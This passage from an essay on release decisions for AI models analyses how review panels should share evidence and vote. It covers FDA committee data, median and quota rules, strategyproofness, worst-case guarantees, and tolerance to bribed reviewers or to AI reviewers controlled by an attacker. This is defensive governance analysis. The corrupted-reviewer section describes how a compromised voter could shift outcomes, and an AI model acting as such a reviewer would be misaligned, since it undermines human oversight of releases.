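Drugs reviewed under simultaneous voting also seem to have turned out better. Of 70 drugs that the committees recommended under sequential voting and the FDA approved, 6 (8.6%) later left the market because of safety or efficacy problems, compared with 5 of 145 (3.4%) under simultaneous voting. Among drugs that reached the market without a boxed warning, the FDA's most serious kind, 14 of the 43 reviewed under sequential voting later received one, compared with 6 of the 68 reviewed under simultaneous voting. The share of drugs the committees recommended rose slightly after the change, from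 67% to 72%, so they had not simply become stricter.

These outcomes are limited evidence because every committee switched on the same day, leaving no control group, and the FDA was tightening its conflict-of-interest rules in the same period. Older drugs have also had more time to receive new warnings or be withdrawn. An analysis that allowed for this found a significant improvement in new boxed warnings but not in withdrawals, of which there were only 11.

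Simultaneous voting doesn't remove every effect of speaking order. *Does Seating Location Impact Voting Behavior on Food and Drug Administration Advisory Committees?* looked at meetings of one FDA device panel from 1997 to 2005 in which at least one member dissented. Members whose seats made them speak later were more likely to end up in the minority, under both sequential and simultaneous voting. This doesn't rule out herding, which should make later speakers join the majority, because the sample leaves out unanimous votes, where successful herding would show up. The result does suggest that the first few speakers can settle a discussion, leaving the later ones to agree or dissent.

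### Discussion, written evidence and secrecy

A designer could take all this as a reason to keep the reviewers apart and count their votes. This would lose nothing in the simple version of the illustrative panel. Each reviewer's evidence there is either good or bad, so a vote conveys all of it, and a 4-of-5 quota already makes the best use of five such votes.

Suppose four reviewers found nothing wrong and the fifth got the model to write a working attack on a power grid. If they vote without discussion, the vote is four to one and the model is deployed. If the fifth reviewer can show the others what she found, they will almost certainly change their minds. Under a quota, a decisive finding counts the same as vague unease, so the binding vote should come after the reviewers have seen each other's evidence.

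However, once five reviewers have discussed and pooled their evidence, they will tend to vote alike, so the quota does little to filter out their mistakes. The public's protection then depends on how much good evidence the group demands before it agrees to a release. If the reviewers agree to release models on three good sets of evidence out of five, they will pass 16% of unsafe models whether the formal quota is three, four or five. A 5–0 vote after discussion is also much weaker evidence of safety than five separate approvals would be.

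For this reason, each reviewer should submit her findings and a provisional verdict in writing before she sees anyone else's. The panel can circulate the findings before the meeting and keep the provisional verdicts sealed until after the final vote. This follows the advice in *Incentivizing Information Exchange Within Groups* to "share information, but suppress sharing of judgments". The sealed verdicts show the final decision-maker what the reviewers thought before they influenced each other, and over many cases they help the designer estimate how correlated the reviewers' errors are. It is also harder for a reviewer to misstate her findings in writing than to give a false one-word answer in a straw poll, especially if the findings include test logs the others can check.

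Sealing the verdicts does rule out the straw poll that makes unanimity work in Coughlan's model. If the law or the developer's policy requires unanimity, reviewers have to learn from each other's findings what they would have learned from the poll. A panel whose findings are hard to summarise may do better to reveal the provisional verdicts, all at once, before the final vote. A well-chosen quota makes this less necessary.

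The case for withholding verdicts is even stronger for AI reviewers, because six language models did badly when they all received a peer message with the wrong label. Withholding verdicts is also easy, since a developer can run each reviewer without showing it the others' output.

There is a case for having junior reviewers speak first in the meeting. *Information Aggregation in Debate* mentions a rule in the Talmud that the lesser judges give their opinions before the chief, so that they don't have to contradict him. Newham and Midjord's finding about temporary members also supports this order, because newcomers who speak early have fewer people to follow. If nobody is clearly senior, the panel can draw the order at random for each model, which at least prevents the same person from framing every discussion.

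The final vote should be simultaneous, and the evidence for this is better than for any of the other choices here. Whether to publish afterwards how each reviewer voted is harder to decide. The FDA does this and requires members to explain their votes, so the agency gets reasons as well as numbers. Keeping votes secret protects reviewers from pressure by the developer or the public, but nobody can then ask a reviewer why she approved a model that turned out to be dangerous.

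How reviewers vote depends partly on how much they care about how their vote looks. *Over-Caution of Large Committees of Experts* points out that when a vote is unlikely to be pivotal, members have less reason to vote for the right outcome and more reason to vote in their own interest. With five sincere reviewers and a 4-of-5 quota, each is pivotal about 25% of the time, so concern for the outcome should still matter a good deal. In a panel of fifty, it would matter much less, and fear of blame could decide most of the votes.

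A panel could also discuss the evidence without voting, leaving the decision-maker to draw conclusions from the discussion. People who have served on advisory panels seem to dislike this idea. The Federation of American Scientists' *The Future of Voting for FDA Advisory Committees* reports a survey of more than 400 current and former FDA committee members, 95% of whom wanted to keep voting on the benefits and risks of medical products. Without a vote, outsiders would also find it much harder to tell when a developer had released a model against its reviewers' advice.

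## Choosing a level of release when reviewers accept different amounts of risk

Sharing findings won't settle a disagreement over how much risk to accept, and a yes-or-no vote gives the losing side nothing it wants. If the panel instead chooses from a scale of release levels, it can compromise on a level in between. The scale also offers a way around the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, which assumes that voters might rank the options in any order.

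### Five levels and five reviewers

Suppose the reviewers agree on what each step up the scale would add. The figures are invented, and the units are arbitrary.

| Level | Who can use the model | Added benefit | Added expected harm | Benefit per unit of harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Nobody outside the developer | – | – | – |
| 1 | A few outside testers | 9 | 0.5 | 18 |
| 2 | Vetted organisations, such as hospitals and security firms | 7 | 0.5 | 14 |
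| 3 | The public, with the riskiest functions switched off | 7 | 1 | 7 |
| 4 | The public, with every function | 4 | 2 | 2 |

The reviewers differ only in how heavily they weigh harm. E gives a unit of harm 16 times the weight of a unit of benefit. She prefers level 1 because the first step returns 18 units of benefit per unit of harm, while the second returns only 14. D uses a weight of 12 and prefers level 2. C and B use weights of 5 and 4, and both prefer level 3. A uses a weight of 1 and prefers level 4.

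These preferences are single-peaked because each step offers less benefit for its added risk than the one before, so each reviewer wants every step up to some point and none after it. If the last step offered more benefit for its added risk than the third, a reviewer might prefer both level 2 and level 4 to level 3, and her preferences would have two peaks.

The designer can make single-peaked preferences more likely by nesting the levels, so that each one permits everything the previous one did. At level 3, for example, the vetted organisations should keep the full model while the public gets the restricted one. If those organisations lost the full model, a reviewer who mainly feared the riskiest functions might consider level 3 safer than level 2, and the reviewers would no longer agree on the order of the levels. Level 0 still lets the developer's own staff use the model, so a panel that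 worries about internal use needs a separate vote on it.

The order also has to be set before anyone votes. The survey *Preference Restrictions in Computational Social Choice* (2022) points out that if the rule worked out the order from the ballots, a voter could manipulate the order.

### Why averaging fails

Averaging the reviewers' preferred levels and rounding to the nearest one can reward a reviewer for misreporting her preference. Here the average is 2.6, which rounds to 3. If E reports 0 instead of her true preference of 1, the average falls to 2.4 and the panel releases the model at level 2, which she prefers.

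The others can do the same. B can restore level 3 by claiming to want 4, which brings the average back to 2.6. D can then report 0, which lowers the average to 2.2 and the level to 2. C can also claim 4, but that raises the average only to 2.4, so the level stays at 2. Nobody can now gain by changing their report. Four of the five reports are false, and a reader of the ballots would think that the reviewers all held extreme views.

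In a 1907 letter to *Nature*, Francis Galton objected to averaging the estimates of a group, such as a jury assessing damages or a council deciding how much money to set aside. He argued that the average gives power to "'cranks' in proportion to their crankiness" (quoted in Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi, *Optimal Voting Rules*, 2016). He recommended the median estimate instead, because a majority would reject any other as too high or too low.

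Averaging also treats the step from level 0 to level 1 as equal to the step from level 3 to level 4, although the second step adds four times as much expected harm. The median avoids this problem because it depends only on the order of the levels.

### Why the median is strategyproof

The median of 1, 2, 3, 3 and 4 is 3, and it is still 3 if E reports 0.

To see that no reviewer can ever gain by misreporting, fix the other four reports and put them in order, $y_1 \le y_2 \le y_3 \le y_4$. If the remaining reviewer reports $r$, the median of all five is

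$$f(r) = \operatorname{med}(y_2, r, y_3)$$

The other four reviewers have therefore limited the outcome to the range from $y_2$ to $y_3$. If her preferred level lies in that range, she gets it by reporting honestly. If it lies below the range, an honest report leads to $y_2$, and any other report leads to $y_2$ or a higher level. She likes levels above $y_2$ even less, because her preferences are single-peaked. The same argument applies in reverse if her preferred level lies above the range.

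The proof still holds if she dislikes moves in one direction from her preferred level more than moves in the other. For example, a reviewer who prefers level 2 may think level 3 far worse than level 0, and she still does best by reporting 2.

As with approval quotas, the proof assumes that learning the other votes would not change a reviewer's preference, so reviewers should share their evidence before they vote on the level.

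### Moulin's theorem

The median is one member of a larger family that Hervé Moulin described in 1980. The designer adds some fixed votes, now usually called phantom votes, to the real ones and takes the median of them all. With $n$ reviewers whose preferred levels are $p_1, \dots, p_n$, and $n-1$ phantoms $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1}$, the outcome is

$$f = \operatorname{med}(p_1, \dots, p_n, \alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_{n-1})$$

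A panel of five reviewers has four phantoms, which are fixed votes counted with the reviewers' own when taking the median. If two phantoms are at level 0 and two are at level 4, they cancel out and the result is the median of the reviewers' votes. If all four are at level 2, the panel releases the model at level 2 unless every reviewer votes for a higher level or every reviewer votes for a lower one.

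Moulin's theorem shows that these are the only rules that are strategyproof, anonymous (they treat all reviewers alike) and Pareto efficient (they never choose a level when everyone would prefer another). The theorem assumes that each reviewer may have any single-peaked preference on the scale. Weymark (2011), in *A unified approach to strategy-proofness for single-peaked preferences*, proves it for any set of two or more points on a line, which covers a five-level scale. Moulin had also assumed that the rule uses only the reviewers' preferred levels, but Weymark shows that this follows from the other conditions.

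Dropping one of the conditions gives the designer more options.

- **Without efficiency**, the rule can have $n+1$ phantoms, as long as the levels it can choose have no gaps between them. For example, three phantoms at level 0 and three at level 3 give the ordinary median but never allow general release. This might suit a panel operating under a legal limit. It is inefficient because the limit holds even if all five reviewers want level 4.
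- **Without anonymity**, the rule can depend on who casts each vote. The general form sets a parameter for every possible group of reviewers, which makes 32 for a panel of five. *Obvious group manipulations in voting* (2026) gives a recent statement of it. One such rule takes the median but goes above level 2 only as far as the panel's cyber specialist accepts.
- **Without single-peaked preferences**, these rules still produce an outcome, but as *Safe manipulation of tops-only voting rules* (2026) notes, they are no longer strategyproof.

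The five reviewers in the example can't have every single-peaked preference, because they differ only in how they weigh harm. For preferences of this kind, Gershkov and colleagues use a 2009 result by Alejandro Saporiti, which leads to the same family of rules. They also count the rules in the family. Five reviewers and five levels allow 70 rules, one for each way of placing four phantoms on the levels. When 658 members of the German parliament chose between four options for the seat of government in 1991, there were 47,698,420 possible rules.

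### The same rules as quotas

Phantom votes are awkward to explain to a panel, but the designer can describe the same rules as quotas. For each level above 0, she counts the reviewers who want at least that level of release. The panel then chooses the highest level whose count meets the quota.

| Level | Reviewers who want at least this level | 3-of-5 | 4-of-5 | 5-of-5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | Pass | Pass | Pass |
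| 2 | 4 | Pass | Pass | Fail |
| 3 | 3 | Pass | Fail | Fail |
| 4 | 1 | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Majority rule gives level 3, a four-of-five quota gives level 2, and unanimity gives level 1. In general, if at least k reviewers must want a given level or higher, the panel chooses the k-th highest preferred level, because that is the highest level that meets the requirement. A k-of-n quota puts k − 1 phantoms at the bottom of the scale and n − k at the top. If the scale has only two levels, this is the ordinary approval quota.

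Reviewers should state on the ballot how far they want the release to go, rather than whether they find a particular level acceptable. E prefers level 1, but she may well like level 2 better than no release, so she might call level 2 acceptable if asked.

The quota can also differ between levels. The panel could require three approvals for levels 1 and 2, four for level 3 and all five for level 4. Some American states similarly require more votes for larger tax increases. Gershkov and colleagues give the example of Nebraska, where the legislature could raise property taxes in line with consumer prices by simple majority. Larger increases of up to 5% needed three quarters of the votes, and anything above 5% needed a referendum.

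The quota must never fall as the level rises. Suppose level 2 requires four approvals and level 3 only three. If everyone votes honestly, both levels pass and the panel chooses level 3. Reviewer D likes level 2 best. If she votes against it, it gets only three approvals and fails, so a panel that moves up one level at a time stops at level 1. She gains from this vote if she prefers level 1 to level 3.

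Gershkov and colleagues prove that quotas that never fall as the level rises produce exactly Moulin's family. In their model, the panel votes on one step at a time, and honest voting is an equilibrium even if the reviewers see all earlier votes. A sealed ballot on which each reviewer writes one number is still safer, because when everyone writes at the same time, no one can make their vote depend on another's. In a vote by steps, A could threaten to support level 4 unless D opposes level 2, and if D believed this, honesty might no longer be her best choice.

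### Choosing the quota from costs

To choose between the quotas, the designer must decide how bad it is to go above a reviewer's preferred level compared with staying below it. Suppose she assigns a penalty of $w$ for each level above a reviewer's preference and 1 for each level below it, and wants the lowest total penalty across the panel.

Moving up one level helps every reviewer who wants at least the new level and hurts all the others. If $a$ reviewers want it, the move saves $a$ and costs $w(n-a)$, so it is worth making when

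$$a > \frac{w}{1+w}\,n$$

The panel should therefore choose the lowest level at which at least $1/(1 + w)$ of the reviewers want nothing higher. This is the $1/(1 + w)$ quantile of their preferred levels, which is the median when $w$ is 1.

With $w = 3$, the share of reviewers who want nothing above a level has to reach a quarter for the panel to stop there. Only one reviewer in five wants nothing above level 1, but two in five want nothing above level 2, so the panel stops at level 2. The totals give the same result.

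| Level chosen | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost at w = 3 | 13 | 8 | 7 | 10 | 21 |

With five reviewers, majority rule is best when $w$ is between about 0.67 and 1.5, requiring four approvals is best between 1.5 and 4, and requiring unanimity is best above 4. The designer needs only a rough idea of $w$, as with κ.

However, a designer would be wrong to set $w$ at 20 just because a false release is 20 times as bad as a false refusal. The reviewers have already allowed for that harm in choosing their preferred levels, and E chose level 1 because she weighs it so heavily. A high $w$ would count that caution twice. A designer might still want $w$ above 1, for example if she suspects that the developer picked lenient reviewers or if a release would be hard to reverse.

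Unanimity has a separate justification. In *Optimal Mechanism Design without Money*, an earlier version of their work, Gershkov, Moldovanu and Shi (2013) consider a designer who judges every outcome by how the worst-off person fares. In their model, she would always choose the lowest level anyone prefers, which on a safety panel is the level preferred by the most cautious reviewer.

### The best rule without payments

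A single $w$ treats every step alike. In the table of levels, the last step adds four times as much expected harm as the first, so reviewers who oppose the last step might well have more to lose than those who oppose the first. The main result of *Optimal Voting Rules* allows for such differences. It finds the rule that gives reviewers the highest expected total benefit among all deterministic, strategyproof, anonymous and efficient rules.

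The designer doesn't know how cautious each reviewer is, but she knows how caution varies among the people who might sit on the panel. For each step, she works out the average gain $G$ among those who would want it and the average loss $L$ among those who would not. If $a$ of the $n$ reviewers want the step, the panel should take it when

$$a\,G > (n-a)\,L$$

The required number of approvals is therefore the smallest whole number above $nL/(L+G)$. If $L/G$ is the same at every step, this is the quantile rule with $w = L/G$. The result assumes that the reviewers' tolerances are independent draws from the same distribution and that $L/G$ rises from each step to the next. Without the second condition, the required number of approvals could fall as the level of release rises.

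Suppose the weights that potential reviewers give to harm are spread evenly between 0 and 20. The step to level 3 adds 7 units of benefit and 1 of harm, so anyone with a weight below 7 wants it. These supporters have an average weight of 3.5, so they gain 7 − 3.5 = 3.5 on average. Opponents have an average weight of 13.5, so they lose 6.5 on average. With five reviewers, four approvals are enough, because the supporters' expected gain of 4 × 3.5 = 14 exceeds the single opponent's expected loss of 6.5. Three approvals are not enough, because the expected gain of 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 is less than the expected loss of 2 × 6.5 = 13.

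| Step to level | Potential reviewers opposed | Average gain of supporters | Average loss of opponents | Approvals required |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 2 | 30% | 3.5 | 1.5 | 2 |
| 3 | 65% | 3.5 | 6.5 | 4 |
| 4 | 90% | 2 | 18 | 5 |

With an even spread like this, the share of approvals required for each step is just above the share of potential reviewers who oppose it. When nearly all potential reviewers would oppose a step, its few supporters gain little and its opponents lose a lot on average, so the panel should take it only if all five members support it.

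The five reviewers in the example would again choose level 2. A designer who knew their exact weights would also choose it, because at level 3 the reviewers would gain 5 × 7 = 35 in benefit and lose 38 in weighted harm. But if D's weight were 8 instead of 12, the weighted harm would be 34, and level 3 would be better. D would still report level 2, so the rule would still choose level 2.

To use this result, the designer has to know how risk tolerance is distributed among potential reviewers, and how much people of each tolerance gain or lose at each step, measured on a scale that lets her add one person's loss to another's. For a panel of five safety experts, she would have to guess most of this. Surveying a wider pool of experts about hypothetical models might help, though respondents could also exaggerate if they knew how she would use their answers.

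Reviewers' tolerances may also be correlated. A serious incident, for example, might make every reviewer more cautious at once. Gershkov and colleagues extend the result to this case under stricter conditions, but the designer then also needs to know how likely each such situation is and how tolerances are distributed in it. Correlation strengthens the case for quotas that vary with the level, because a single quota can then fall short of the best rule however large the group is, whereas with independent tolerances it does almost as well once the group is large.

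Maximising the reviewers' satisfaction also makes sense only if their risk tolerances are representative of the public's. If the developer chose the panel, the formula makes the developer's preferences look like an objective result.

Even so, a designer can use the main idea without the formula. Gershkov and colleagues suggest that in practice a rule could switch just once between a low quota and a high one. For the illustrative panel, this could mean requiring three approvals for levels 1 and 2, and four for anything that reaches the public. This rule would be easy to explain and wouldn't require estimating anyone's tolerance, but nobody could claim it was the best possible rule.

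### When reviewers coordinate

Weymark notes that all the rules in Moulin's family also resist manipulation by groups, meaning that no set of reviewers can all benefit by misreporting together.

The quota version shows why. Suppose the panel would choose level 2 if everyone were honest, and a group tries to raise the outcome to level 3 or higher. Level 3 had too few honest approvals, so at least one group member who didn't want it must now vote for it. She preferred level 2 or lower, so she likes the new outcome less. Similarly, a group can lower the outcome only if a member who preferred level 2 or higher votes against level 2, and she also likes the new outcome less.

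The result applies to one decision at a time and assumes that reviewers care only about the level chosen. D could agree to vote for level 3 on this model if A promised to support a stricter level on the next one, and both might be better off. A reviewer who has taken a bribe isn't voting on her preferences, so how far she can move the outcome has to be judged by the worst case.

### Letting reviewers see that honesty is safe

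A rule can be strategyproof without this being obvious to the reviewers. E wants level 1 and sees that the panel is likely to choose level 3, so she may feel that reporting 0 would at least move the result closer to level 1. It wouldn't help her under the median, but she has to follow a proof to know that.

Economists have a stricter standard, called obvious strategyproofness, for rules that don't require a reviewer to think through what the others might do. A procedure meets it if, whenever a reviewer has to act, the worst possible result of honesty is at least as good for her as the best possible result of departing from it.

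*Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* (2016) shows that the median fails this test with three or more voters. Suppose E votes first and her favourite level is 1. If she reports 1, the other four might all report 4, and the panel would choose 4. If she reports 0, the other four might all report 1, and she would get her favourite. This comparison is unfair because it assumes different votes from the others in each case, but a reviewer who is bad at this sort of reasoning might make it. A 4-of-5 quota fails for the same reason, since four identical votes decide the outcome whatever the fifth reviewer does.

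Unanimity is obviously strategyproof if the panel starts at level 0 and moves up one level at a time until someone says stop. A reviewer who prefers level 2 can safely let the level rise because she can stop it there. If someone else stops it earlier, she still does at least as well as if she had stopped it one level before that. *Gibbard-Satterthwaite Success Stories and Obvious Strategyproofness* also proves that, among rules that choose a level whenever it is everyone's first choice, the only obviously strategyproof ones are combinations of the minimum, the maximum and dictatorship. One type, called "dictatorship with safeguards against extremism", has a single main decision-maker.

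This advantage of unanimity probably doesn't justify choosing it when requiring four approvals has smaller downsides. In the example, unanimity would keep the model at level 1 even though four of the five reviewers want a higher level of release.

A better remedy may be for the ballot to explain the median or the 4-of-5 quota by what a reviewer's own vote does, rather than by how the panel counts the votes. It could say: "The other four votes determine a range of levels. You will get the level in that range closest to the one you write down." For the median, the range runs from the second-lowest of the other votes to the third-lowest. For a 4-of-5 quota, it runs from the lowest to the second-lowest. From this description, a reviewer can see that writing down a false level could only move the outcome away from what she wants. The rule still fails the formal test, and it would be worth trying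 the wording on practice cases to find out whether reviewers believe it.

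## What a rule can guarantee in the worst case

The best quotas in Gershkov and colleagues' model depend on how risk tolerance varies among potential reviewers, which a designer would mostly have to guess. A worst-case guarantee doesn't require that guess, because it holds for every combination of reviewers' preferred levels. It may be weak, though, since it must also cover combinations that rarely occur.

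### Comparing a rule with the best possible level

Without payments, a rule that always picked the best outcome might reward misreporting. *Approximate Mechanism Design without Money* (Procaccia and Tennenholtz, 2013) suggests accepting a somewhat worse outcome to get honest reports, and calculating how much worse it can be. In its main example, a town chooses where on a street to build a library, and each resident wants it close to home. For a safety panel, the street corresponds to the scale of release levels, and a reviewer's loss is the number of levels between the outcome and her preferred level.

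Let $x$ be the list of preferred levels and $C(y, x)$ the cost to the panel of choosing level $y$. The approximation ratio of a rule $f$ is

$$\max_x \frac{C(f(x), x)}{\min_y C(y, x)}$$

A ratio of 1 means the rule always finds the best level. A ratio of 2 means the cost can be twice the lowest possible, but never more.

If we measure an outcome by the reviewers' total distance from it, the median always gives the lowest total, a ratio of 1, since this measure is the earlier total penalty with w = 1. A 4-of-5 quota can give 1.5 times the lowest total, as it does when the preferred levels are 0, 0, 4, 4 and 4 and the quota leads to level 0. Unanimity can give four times the lowest total.

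The designer may care more about the reviewer whose preferred level is furthest from the outcome. Suppose the preferred levels are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4. The median is 4, which is four levels from what the cautious reviewer wants. Level 2 would be within two levels of what everyone wants, so the median's largest distance is twice the smallest possible. A 4-of-5 quota also leads to level 4, while unanimity leads to level 0, four levels from what the other four reviewers want.

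No quota has a ratio above 2. The outcome always lies between the lowest and highest levels that reviewers prefer, so no reviewer is further from it than the width of that range. Even the best possible level leaves some reviewer at least half that width away.

Choosing the midpoint between the extremes would be best for the worst-off reviewer, but it isn't strategyproof. If the extremes are 2 and 4, the midpoint is 3, and the reviewer who prefers level 2 can get level 2 by reporting 0. Like the average, the midpoint depends on how the designer measures distance. Halfway between levels 0 and 4 is level 2 if she counts levels, but level 3 if she counts expected harm.

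Procaccia and Tennenholtz prove that no deterministic strategyproof rule has a ratio below 2 for the worst-off reviewer. Their proof uses a continuous line, but a similar argument works with five levels. Suppose that some rule did better, and that B, C and D all prefer level 2.

- If E prefers level 0 and A prefers level 2, the rule must choose level 1, because every other level is at least two steps from somebody. If A reports 4 instead, the outcome must stay at level 1 or below. Otherwise, a reviewer who prefers level 2 and likes the higher levels better than level 1 would gain by reporting 4.
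- If E prefers level 2 and A prefers level 4, the rule must choose level 3 for the same reason. If E reports 0 instead, the outcome must stay at level 3 or above.

Both cases end with the same reports: 0 from E, 4 from A and 2 from everyone else. The rule can't choose a level that is both at most 1 and at least 3, so no such rule exists.

Payments would remove this limit. Procaccia and Tennenholtz note that participants cannot gain by misreporting under the midpoint rule if each pays the distance her report moves the midpoint. In the example with one reviewer at 0 and four at 4, the cautious reviewer would pay 2, because her report moves the midpoint from 4 to 2, and the others would pay nothing.

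*Strategyproof Approximation Mechanisms for Location on Networks* (2009) shows that even a dictatorship achieves a ratio of 2, so that ratio alone does little to recommend a rule. A designer should also look at the total distance, which can be four times the minimum when one of five reviewers decides alone. *Approximately Optimal Mechanisms for Strategyproof Facility Location* (2013) considers measures between the two. If the measure is the square root of the sum of squared distances, the median has a ratio of about 1.41, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better.

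### Whether to use a lottery

Procaccia and Tennenholtz lower the ratio for the worst-off reviewer from 2 to 1.5 by choosing the level at random. Their rule picks the lowest preferred level with probability 1/4, the highest with probability 1/4 and the midpoint between them with probability 1/2. If the preferred levels are 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the worst-off reviewer is 4 away from the chosen level half the time and 2 away the other half. The average is 3, which is 1.5 times the best possible distance of 2. They prove that no strategyproof random rule has a lower ratio.

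The rule sets the probabilities so that reviewers gain nothing by exaggerating. If the most cautious reviewer reports one level lower than she prefers, the lowest outcome moves one level away from her preferred level and the midpoint moves half a level towards it. These effects cancel out because the midpoint is twice as likely as the lowest outcome.

The gain and loss from misreporting cancel only if E cares about nothing but her expected distance from the outcome, which isn't true of the illustrative panel. Its preferred levels run from 1 to 4, and replacing the midpoint of 2.5 with an even chance of level 2 or level 3 gives each of levels 1 to 4 a probability of 1/4. If E reports 0 instead of 1, she swaps a quarter chance of level 1 for level 0, and a quarter chance of level 3 for level 2. By her own weighing of benefit and harm, the first swap leaves her 1 unit worse off and the second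 leaves her 9 units better off, so she gains by misreporting.

The lottery also does worse than an ordinary quota on this panel. The median and the 4-of-5 quota both leave the worst-off reviewer two levels away, the best possible result, while the lottery leaves the worst-off reviewer 2.5 levels away on average. The lottery has a better ratio only because it does better in the worst case.

Such a lottery would be hard to defend for a serious release decision. If four reviewers wanted no release and one wanted general release, the model would get general release a quarter of the time. Judging a rule by its average result is reasonable for small, repeated decisions, but a single dangerous release may be irreversible, and the people it harmed would learn that the panel had drawn lots. A developer given a low release level would also have a reason to resubmit the model and hope for a better draw.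 Drawing lots to choose the reviewers, or to choose between neighbouring levels that the panel already finds acceptable, seems much easier to justify.

Lotteries help less when the outcome has several dimensions, such as separate limits on who can use a model and what it can do. *Maximum-Cost Strategic Facility Location* (Hastings and Ivkov, 2026) proves that no strategyproof lottery can keep the ratio a fixed amount below 2 for every number of participants and dimensions. The only lottery it lists with a ratio below 2 in higher dimensions has a ratio of 2 − 1/n for n reviewers, or 1.8 for five.

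### Corrupted reviewers

So far, we have assumed that reviewers report whatever serves their own preferences. A bribed reviewer, or an AI reviewer that an attacker controls, might report anything. Suppose b of the n reviewers are corrupted and the others are honest. Under a k-of-n quota, the outcome is the k-th highest report.

For the outcome to be higher than any honest reviewer wants, at least k reports must be above the highest honest one. Only corrupted reviewers would submit such reports, so this can't happen if b is less than k. If b is at least k, they can all report 4 and get it. For the outcome to be lower than any honest reviewer wants, at least n − k + 1 reports must be below the lowest honest one, which can't happen if b is at most n − k. The outcome is therefore certain to stay within the honest reviewers' range exactly when

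$$b < k \le n - b$$

A quota can meet this condition only if n is at least 2b + 1, so the honest reviewers must be a majority. The table shows how many corrupted reviewers a panel of five can tolerate.

| Quota | Without going above the honest range | Without going below it | Without doing either |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2-of-5 | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| 3-of-5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 4-of-5 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 5-of-5 | 4 | 0 | 0 |

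Deligkas, Eiben and colleagues (2025) find the same range of quotas in a related problem in *Mechanism Design with Outliers and Predictions*. They leave out the z participants furthest from the outcome, so that a few extreme views don't dominate, and judge a rule by how far its outcome is from the worst-off of those who remain. Any quota from z + 1 to n − z then has a ratio of 2, and no deterministic strategyproof rule does better. If z is at least half of the n participants but leaves two or more, no such rule has a finite ratio.

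Leaving out extreme views can weaken the guarantee. With five reviewers, the median still gives the lowest total distance if the designer leaves out one of them, but it can give twice the lowest total if she leaves out two. For example, if the preferred levels are 0, 0, 2, 4 and 4, the median of 2 is a total of four levels from its three nearest reviewers, while level 0 is a total of two levels from its nearest three.

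Keeping the outcome within the range of levels that honest reviewers prefer is a modest guarantee, because a corrupted reviewer can still move the outcome within that range. On the illustrative panel, the four reviewers other than A prefer levels 1, 2, 3 and 3. If A is corrupted and the other four are honest, the 4-of-5 quota lets A bring about level 1 by reporting a low number or level 2 by reporting a high one.

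When the only options are release and refusal, the guarantee holds only when all honest reviewers agree. If they disagree, a corrupted vote can decide the outcome. This table shows the effect on the illustrative panel under a 4-of-5 quota, assuming honest reviewers err independently.

| Reviewers | Unsafe model passes | Safe model passes | Loss at κ = 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All five honest | 3.1% | 92% | 0.24 |
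| One always approves | 8.4% | 95% | 0.47 |
| One always refuses | 0.8% | 66% | 0.38 |
| Two always approve | 22% | 97% | 1.11 |

A reviewer who always approves or always refuses has the same effect on pass rates as a missing reviewer whose silence counts as approval or refusal. For example, if one reviewer always approves, an unsafe model needs approval from only three of the four honest reviewers. The probability that at least three of them approve is 4 × 0.3³ × 0.7 + 0.3⁴ = 0.084.

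Two reviewers who always approve can't force a release that every honest reviewer opposes, so the guarantee against going too high still holds. But the panel then does worse than refusing every model, which has a loss of 1. A designer who expects corruption should therefore calculate the error rates as well as check the condition on b and k.

The 4-of-5 quota is also the best choice against a single corrupted reviewer whose aims are unknown. In the worst case, this reviewer knows whether each model is safe and always votes the wrong way. The loss is then 0.76 under 4-of-5, 1.04 under unanimity and 1.79 under majority rule. A larger panel reduces the damage. With nine reviewers and a quota of seven, one reviewer who always approves raises the false release rate from 0.4% to 1.1%, still below the rate for five honest reviewers under a 4-of-5 quota.

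### What a yes-or-no ballot hides

Even when reviewers are honest, a ballot that records only approval or refusal doesn't show whether a preference is slight or strong. Distortion measures how much this can matter. It is the total satisfaction the best option would have given, divided by the total the chosen option gives, in the worst case consistent with the ballots.

Suppose each of five reviewers has one unit of satisfaction to divide between release and refusal, and votes for the option that gets more of it. Under majority rule, three reviewers who barely favour release can outvote two who care only about refusal. Release then has a total of about 1.5 and refusal about 3.5, so the distortion, the worst-case ratio of the rejected option's total to the chosen option's, is 2.33. If release instead needs four of the five votes, the ratio is at most 1.5 when the model is released, because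 at least four reviewers must favour release. But the ratio can reach about 4 when the model is refused, because two reviewers who barely favour refusal can block three who care only about release.

These bounds depend on every reviewer having the same total utility to divide among the options. If some reviewers can care far more than others, no quota has finite distortion.

*The Distortion of Threshold Approval Multiwinner Voting* (Latifian, Nilipour and Voudouris, 2026) studies more options under the same condition. In the simplest case, each voter approves every option worth at least a set share of her total. With m options, a deterministic rule can then keep the distortion to at most 4m. For five release levels, each reviewer would approve every level worth at least a tenth of her total, and the panel would choose the level with the most approvals. The distortion would be at most 20,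 and no deterministic rule that uses a single threshold can guarantee less than 3.

A lottery lowers the upper bound to 2√m, or about 4.5 for five levels, but half the time it picks a level at random. A model would therefore have at least a 10% chance of general release however the reviewers voted. A deterministic rule can do about as well by asking reviewers for more detail. With three thresholds, which sort the levels into four grades, its upper bound is about 4.3.

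However, these bounds assume that reviewers vote honestly, and a ballot with more grades gives them more room to exaggerate. Written findings that colleagues can check are a better way to convey grave concern than an extra grade.

### Using an outside prediction

A designer may also have a prediction of the level that suits the panel best, perhaps from a statistical model trained on past votes. *Strategyproof Facility Location with Prediction* (Chan, Lin and Wang, 2025) analyses a rule called MinMaxP. The rule uses the predicted level if it lies between the lowest and highest reports, and otherwise uses the report closest to it. This is the same as placing all four of Moulin's phantom votes at the predicted level, so the rule is strategyproof as long as the prediction doesn't depend on the current votes.

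For the worst-off reviewer, the ratio is

$$1 + \min(1, \eta)$$

where η is the distance between the predicted level and the best one, divided by the worst-off reviewer's distance at the best one. With preferred levels of 0, 4, 4, 4 and 4, the best level is 2. A prediction of 2 gives a ratio of 1, a prediction of 3 gives 1.5, and a prediction of 4 gives 2. Chan and colleagues prove that MinMaxP is the only deterministic strategyproof rule that improves on 2 when the prediction is right and still has a finite ratio when it is wrong.

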